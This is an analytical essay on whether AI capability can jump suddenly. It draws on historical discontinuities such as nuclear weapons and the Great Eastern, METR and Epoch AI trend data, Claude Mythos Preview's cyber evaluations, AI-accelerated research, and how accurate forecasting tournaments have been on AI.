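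People who expect sudden progress in AI, including Yudkowsky, have compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace thought this analogy was unrelated to the jump in explosive power, because it concerns a single pile of uranium that goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds fuel. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* likewise attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power is therefore no evidence that a self-improving AI would take off like a chain reaction.

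The role of money is harder to separate from that of physics. Most physicists did not believe a nuclear bomb was possible until about 1939. Within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on it, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. The spending made the jump possible, but the United States may have spent so much because such a jump was in prospect.

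The jump disappears if the measure is cost. Each ton of explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost roughly $16,800 in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. One possible explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. But cost per ton leaves out much of what mattered in war, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target instead.

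The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons did not bring an equal jump in political power. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, but did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Some commenters thought it had a decisive advantage and chose not to press it, while others pointed out that it had few bombs and only slow aircraft to carry them.

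### The first transatlantic flight

Passenger ships raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. At their earlier rate of progress, ships would have needed 361 years to gain those 80 knots. About ten years had passed since the 1909 record, so AI Impacts put the flight 351 years ahead of the trend. If we instead treat the ships' progress as exponential, at 1.3% a year, the flight was only about 100 years ahead.

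Planes gradually became faster for sixteen years before they had enough range to cross the Atlantic, so all of that progress appeared in the Atlantic speed record at once. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet at a time, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

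The ballistic missile on the list followed the same pattern. It has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the first one with enough range was bound to break the record by a huge margin. A forecaster who watched only Atlantic crossings would have had no warning of either jump, but could have seen both coming by also following the speed and range of planes and rockets. AI progress may be hidden in the same way where a system must reach a certain reliability before anyone can use it for a job, and in those cases the trend to follow is reliability.

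### The *Great Eastern*

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of every kind, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the British navy's biggest warships. Three years before the launch, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than those warships. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 by weight.

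Warships had actually been growing faster than exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) also fits them with a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper until it reaches infinity on a particular date:

tonnage = (1 / (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data, and the curve reaches infinity in about 1869. The curve implies that ships of every size would exist by then, so a ship in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however large it was. The same approach gives 13 years for the ship's weight.

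The hyperbola removes the jump but fails as a forecast. It reaches infinite ship size in 1869, yet nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure that never filled its cargo holds. Its size seems to have come partly from Brunel's ambition rather than from demand for such a ship.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere found a similar problem in records for travel around the world. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit one year ahead of its trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time, a logarithmic scale. A record-breaking flight around the world in 1931 was 11 years ahead by the first measure and 40.5 by the second. The logarithmic scale makes these jumps bigger, but the exponential trend made Alcock and Brown's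 smaller, so neither choice is always the cautious one. A forecaster should therefore choose the curve before looking at the event, and report the result under at least one other curve.

### A less selective sample

AI Impacts chose its trends because someone suspected a jump in them, so it called its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. Sempere later tried to correct for this by going through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big, including those in printing, aviation and radar, so the base rate of big jumps among the 50 technologies was 24%.

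Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. This fits the guess, but eight cases are too few to be strong evidence.

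The survey was less selective but also less rigorous. Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article, and admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many. Readers disputed several entries. One noted that the use of petroleum can shoot up when it replaces a worse fuel, without any jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel. Sempere had also counted a type of transistor invented in 1959, but another reader cited data in which computation per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate.

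This estimate also depends on which years are counted. Sempere first counted from the first mention of each technology and found an average wait of 1,055 years for a big jump, or about 0.1% a year. Sempere then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if later, which reduced the average wait to 88 years, or about 1% a year. Both rates apply only to technologies that have a big jump at some point.

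A forecaster can combine the two studies roughly. In trends that had a large robust jump, such jumps accounted for 38% of the progress. If only 8% of technologies ever have one, the chance that a given technology passes a given level during such a jump is 0.08 × 0.38, or about 3%, instead of 14%. One of Sempere's critics argued similarly that a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history is compatible with a chance of 5% or less that one happens when AI first reaches human level. Sempere instead raised the chance of a large robust jump in AI at some point from about 10% to 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 looked like a possible jump, but said this adjustment was not principled.

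The 3% is a reasonable starting point for forecasting a jump of more than a century ahead of trend. It leaves out the shorter jumps that would matter most in AI, and neither study gives a comparable figure for those.

### Which measures jump

Jumps were much more common on some kinds of measure than on others. AI Impacts separated *features*, which are desirable but not the main purpose of a technology, from measures of overall performance:

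| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more, per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust. The pattern fits the idea that people smooth out progress on whatever they are trying hardest to improve. For example, speeds across the Atlantic rose in small steps while shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and the big jump came from planes.

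If the pattern holds for AI, progress in general ability should be smoother than these base rates suggest, since companies put enormous effort into it. But six performance trends is a small sample, and features are easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find. Smooth progress in general ability could also hide a jump in a narrower ability. A language model might get steadily better at predicting text but suddenly much better at writing code, and only the coding ability might matter to someone trying to seize power.

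AI Impacts studied two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. They rose steadily, with a noticeable four-year jump in 2008 that *performance trends in ai* (2017) links to better hardware. The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Every team mislabeled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011, but in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%. AI Impacts (2020) estimated the jump at three years using the error rate itself, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal.

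I would not read much into either result, is what a cautious forecaster might conclude.

The ImageNet contest was only two years old when AlexNet entered, which is hardly long enough to establish a trend. AlexNet persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks, which shows that a jump of a few years can matter a great deal in AI. *Performance Trends in AI* also describes deep neural networks as a discontinuous advance in speech recognition, although they generally did no better than the existing trend in processing written language.

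One of Sempere's readers thought that a smooth trend on a graph was nearly useless as a guide to AI risk, because a few specialists may watch a number climb while nobody else knows what it means. The Aztecs would hardly have seen the improvement of European ships as continuous, even if the shipbuilders did. This is a strong objection where the concern is a seizure of power, because a group can take its opponents by surprise even if its technology never departed from the trend.

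### Jumps that came from sudden spending

Some jumps happened because someone suddenly spent far more, as the United States did on the atomic bomb. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one critic argued that forecasters should separate these from jumps in the technology itself, because they can check whether anyone is able to spend so much. The critic put the largest AI projects of the time at about $100 million. A five-year secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. But the computing used in the largest AI projects was growing so fast that even such a project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

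Another participant replied that several of AI Impacts' own jumps came from sudden spending, so a forecaster should examine which governments or companies might attempt such spending. Both points seem right. A four-year lead matters just as much to rivals whether it came from money or insight, but the warning signs are different. A spending jump also becomes harder as ordinary budgets grow, because there is less room to exceed them.

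### What happens after a jump

Jumps often marked the start of a faster trend. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record temperature for superconductivity then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, was only 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed, but the record then rose by 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16.

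Part of this link probably comes from the method. AI Impacts usually waited for a third point before recognizing a new trend, so it compared the first points of a faster trend with the old, slower rate, which can make them look like jumps. Grace called the link a quick observation that needed checking. The link also has clear exceptions. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years afterward.

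A later AI Impacts post, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, adds that the first version of a new technology is usually too poor to be very useful. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Progress then tends to speed up, because the first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Computer hardware is an exception, since it improved at a steady rate through major changes in the underlying technology. The author accepted a reader's objection that many of the examples came from AI Impacts' search for jumps, and that AI may have no clear "first version" at all.

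The atomic bomb was a more worrying exception because it was devastating from the start. According to the post, engineers had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret from extremely scarce materials, so they had reason to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. If AI follows the usual pattern, the first system with a dangerous ability will be bad at using it, and other people will have a chance to respond before it improves. They might not have that chance if a developer had to succeed on the first attempt, as the Manhattan Project did.

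## Sudden jumps in measured AI capability

AI's own record is the closest reference class for future AI progress, but it is very short. The series in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with models from 2019. An index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, goes back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The pace of progress clearly changed once in those years, in 2024. Researchers disagree about whether it has changed since.

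### Levels, slopes and noise

A model that scores well above the trend may mark a jump in level, a change in slope, or neither. After a jump in level, later models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, while after a change in slope they improve faster than the old rate. If the high score was only noise, the next model scores close to the old trend.

Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend, which puts it six months ahead. If the score was a fluke, the best model two years later will be close to the old trend. If only the level jumped, it will be about 5 points above the old trend, and if the yearly rate also doubled, about 25 points above. A forecaster can't distinguish these cases on the day of release and has to wait for later models' scores.

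The noise can be large. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 134 on its index, with a confidence interval from 130 to 139. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the interval is as wide as about seven months of progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. For most of its hundred or so software tasks, it paid professionals to do the work and averaged the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt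 at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early May 2026. The rise from 4 to 40 minutes took 21 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, while the rise from 40 minutes to 6 hours took only about 12. The doubling time therefore fell from about six months to under four. This acceleration is easy to miss because the first four readings rise by similar factors of 8, 10 and 9.

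METR is now running out of hard tasks. In May 2026, along with the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A real jump at the top of the scale is now hard to distinguish from measurement error.

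### Putting many tests on one scale

Most AI benchmarks (standard tests) are informative only for a short time. As Epoch AI explains, a test can't separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good one from an excellent one if both score 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

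score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best match all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

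The formula shows why a single test can produce a false jump. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, on an invented benchmark with *α* = 5, the best models would score 0.4% two years before they matched the benchmark's difficulty, 6% one year before, 50% when they matched it, and 94% a year later. Someone watching only this test would see almost no progress, then two years of large gains, then a stall, although capability had risen at a constant rate.

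Combining tests removes that illusion but can hide a real jump. Suppose an index gives equal weight to twenty tests, four of them on hacking, and a new model is twelve months ahead on those four and on trend on the rest. The index would put it only 2.4 months ahead, well within the noise. Ho and colleagues found a mild version of this in their own data, where some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on a test that involves images. A high score on an index can also hide weaknesses. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard the group expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

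Researchers can also miss a jump if they measure a model too early in its training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for solving problems and writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage, does not depend on the second. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed loss as one basis for common limits on AI development. The loss curve could stay smooth while reinforcement learning made the finished models much more capable.

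### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the growth rate of their capability series and dated one to April 2024, when the rate nearly doubled from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. On the ECI, the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

The usual explanation is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers train with much more reinforcement learning. The April date is several months too early for their arrival. But a line with one bend can only change slope, not jump, so if part of the change was a one-off gain in late 2024, the best-fitting bend may come before that gain.

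Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by allowing for both a jump and a change of slope. It repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the result does not establish a precise growth rate.

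The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have done little training for these conditions. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. Still, the faster slope may not apply to work that is hard to check, such as political strategy.

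Ho and colleagues tested how quickly researchers could detect an acceleration in AI progress by simulating one in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. Suppose the chance that an acceleration has begun is 10%, and the method never misses a real one. Then the chance that an alarm is real is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or about 23%. An alarm is therefore worth investigating, even though it is probably false.

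### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Skeptics suspected that the claim was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an *exploit* that takes advantage of it.

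Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly on exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend from early 2025 onward, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The trend covered little more than a year, so these figures are less secure than they would be with a longer record.

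Some people had missed the jump because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, and the gap became obvious only on newer, harder tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also found different degrees of improvement on different tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, but "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks.

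The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A jump in ability could explain the rise, but so could greater effort, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models and people were searching much harder. It is similarly difficult to separate the effects of money and technology in the case of the atomic bomb. A security startup found that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

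The most demanding test was probably curl, widely used and heavily audited software that people had already scanned with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still matter, because people have to check whatever an AI reports.

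Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was not a break in the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. But he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. A forecaster estimating whether such a jump will recur should therefore ask how much larger developers can make their models.

### What a seven-month lead is worth

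A seven-month lead on a measure that doubles every four months is a jump of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4-fold. A trend that grows by 1% a year would take ln(3.4) / ln(1.01), or about 120 years, to grow that much. AI Impacts would count a 3.4-fold jump as large on the slower trend but ignore it on the faster one.

Neither figure is a good guide to a shift in power, because someone who wants to seize power needs a lead over particular opponents. Ignoring any difference in release dates, subtracting GPT-5.5's three months from Mythos Preview's seven gives Mythos Preview's developer a lead of about four months over GPT-5.5's. The organizations under attack are exposed for that whole lead if they need six months to repair their software, but for only a small part of it if they need two weeks.

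It also matters whether a model crosses a threshold. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network that AISI uses to test whole attacks, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because AISI had not published the model's average progress through the attack. For estimating the risk of a seizure of power, the change from no successes to three is more informative than the seven months. Forecasters should look for similar results against targets as well defended as the real ones.

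### A step or a steeper slope

By November 2026, the debate was about whether AI progress in general had sped up again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out and point to a faster rate of progress.

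METR published the scores in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period came after the acceleration of 2024, so this would be a second doubling.

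Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

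A more basic problem is that public series date a model by its release. If a developer finishes a slightly better model every two months but publishes one only every eight, the public sees a jump every eight months and nothing in between, even though progress inside the company was steady. A real jump can also stay hidden until the developer releases the model. METR's public list has further gaps because testing takes at least a week or two and the group skips some models. In May 2026 the list still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Public scores are therefore best read as a minimum for what the leading companies can do, and those companies are among the groups whose sudden advantage would matter most.

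These changes give a rough base rate. If only the 2024 change counts, there has been one change of slope in about five years of the ECI, or 0.2 a year. Including the one at Anthropic raises the rate to 0.4. If such changes occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one more within two years is 33% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher. One or two events are too few for a precise rate, and the second comes from a single company. The calculation also assumes that whatever drives AI progress will stay the same.

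### AI that speeds up AI research

That assumption is doubtful because AI now does part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact figure.

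METR's assessment supports the idea that this work has begun to feed back into progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

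Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called a higher true figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

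Controlled experiments would be better evidence than company estimates, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The programmers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would mean the new results understate its benefits.

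Nor does faster coding lead to equally fast research. METR (2026) modeled this for Anthropic, whose contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before. In its model, the gain in research is

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*s*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*s*−1))

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and *s* is how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coding took half their time, that AI makes it nine times faster, and that *s* is 0.5. The researchers then shift half of their coding time to other work. They produce 4.5 times as much code but only 2.25 times as much research. Even if coding became instant, research would go only four times faster, because people would still have to choose the questions and interpret the results.

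Early evidence suggests that AI is still poor at that other half. Many tests have found that agents can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that such tests leave out open-ended work. It describes a different test, in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

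These failures are compatible with METR's finding of a twofold speed-up, which applies to well-specified tasks and comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. Two papers are a small sample, but the failures suggest that the speed-up is limited as long as people must supply the ideas.

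## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Precedents for advanced AI support conflicting forecasts, and AI's own trends cover only a short period, so many people turn to forecasters with good track records. Their record on AI is now long enough to check. Most of them expected slower progress between 2022 and 2026 than occurred, although earlier generations of AI researchers often predicted advances too early.

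### What the forecasting tournaments showed

The best evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from tournaments in which Tetlock and his colleagues asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. The researchers graded these estimates with *Brier scores*, where lower is better. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

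Superforecasters are people who consistently forecast more accurately than their peers. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they made up only about 1.5% of a group that had volunteered out of interest. Combining their forecasts lowered their score to 0.146 (lower is better), compared with 0.195 for the combined forecasts of other participants.

Tetlock advised people to start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Volunteers who took a short course teaching this and other techniques forecast more accurately than volunteers who had not taken it. That supports using base rates, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them rather than from the other techniques.

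These results come from favorable conditions. The organizers wrote questions with clear answers, and participants forecast many of them and soon learned how they had done. The superforecasters earned their records on questions about events no more than two years away, and Tetlock doubted that much longer forecasts would be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that skill in one subject does not necessarily carry over to another.

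Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to score. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is a 55% chance that it won't happen in thirty years. If it doesn't, a forecaster who said 0% every year would get a perfect score, while one who correctly said 2% would do slightly worse.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend these methods to the year 2100. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

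Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. Predicting other participants' forecasts tests how well people know their peers' opinions, which may have little to do with how well they can predict the future.

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
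|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, so an AI-enabled coup that killed few people would not have counted. The tournament therefore produced no direct estimate of the chance of a seizure of power.

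Superforecasters often started from AI's history, and one participant recalled that many of them suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. The reference class of past AI hype, like that of failed prophecies, measures how often enthusiasts were right. Other arguments for a low risk of extinction were logistical, such as the difficulty of killing millions of people in remote places.

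Participants who gave higher estimates relied less on precedent. Some followed a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith in multiplying the probabilities of successive steps towards catastrophe, but used their own numbers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to take the inside or the outside view, and much less about when advanced AI would arrive.

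Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%.

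The experts in the tournament may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question about extinction can affect the answers even more. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, most of whom had more experience with probabilities or with the subject, but nobody had tested this. The participants' answers may also have been influenced by a list they saw of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

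### Forecasts against outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
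|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the first three tests, AI scored much higher than participants had expected. It reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035.

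Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now trust the experts more. Under Bayes' rule, trust in each group changes in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual result. If the general improvement of language models was the single cause of all four surprises, the average probabilities are a fair guide, and the experts' share of the trust rises from 50% to 72%. If the four surprises were independent, multiplying the probabilities would raise the experts' share to more than 98%. The first figure is probably closer, because the same few models drove all four results.

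The experts' advantage disappeared across the full set of questions, where the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. They were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general, and a rule of expecting everything sooner would have made some of their forecasts worse.

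Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions favored both rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

### Why the AI forecasts were too low

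These misses could mean that base rates are useless for AI, that forecasters used the wrong ones, or that they understood AI's progress but misjudged how it would affect test scores. Later surveys help distinguish these explanations.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the best scores of 2025:

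| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and considered only how hard the test was. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

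A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted scores on FrontierMath less accurately, despite having more recent information. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when he joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most other forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but AI reached 53% a year early.

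Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by equal amounts, when a rise from 2% to 4% on a new test can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

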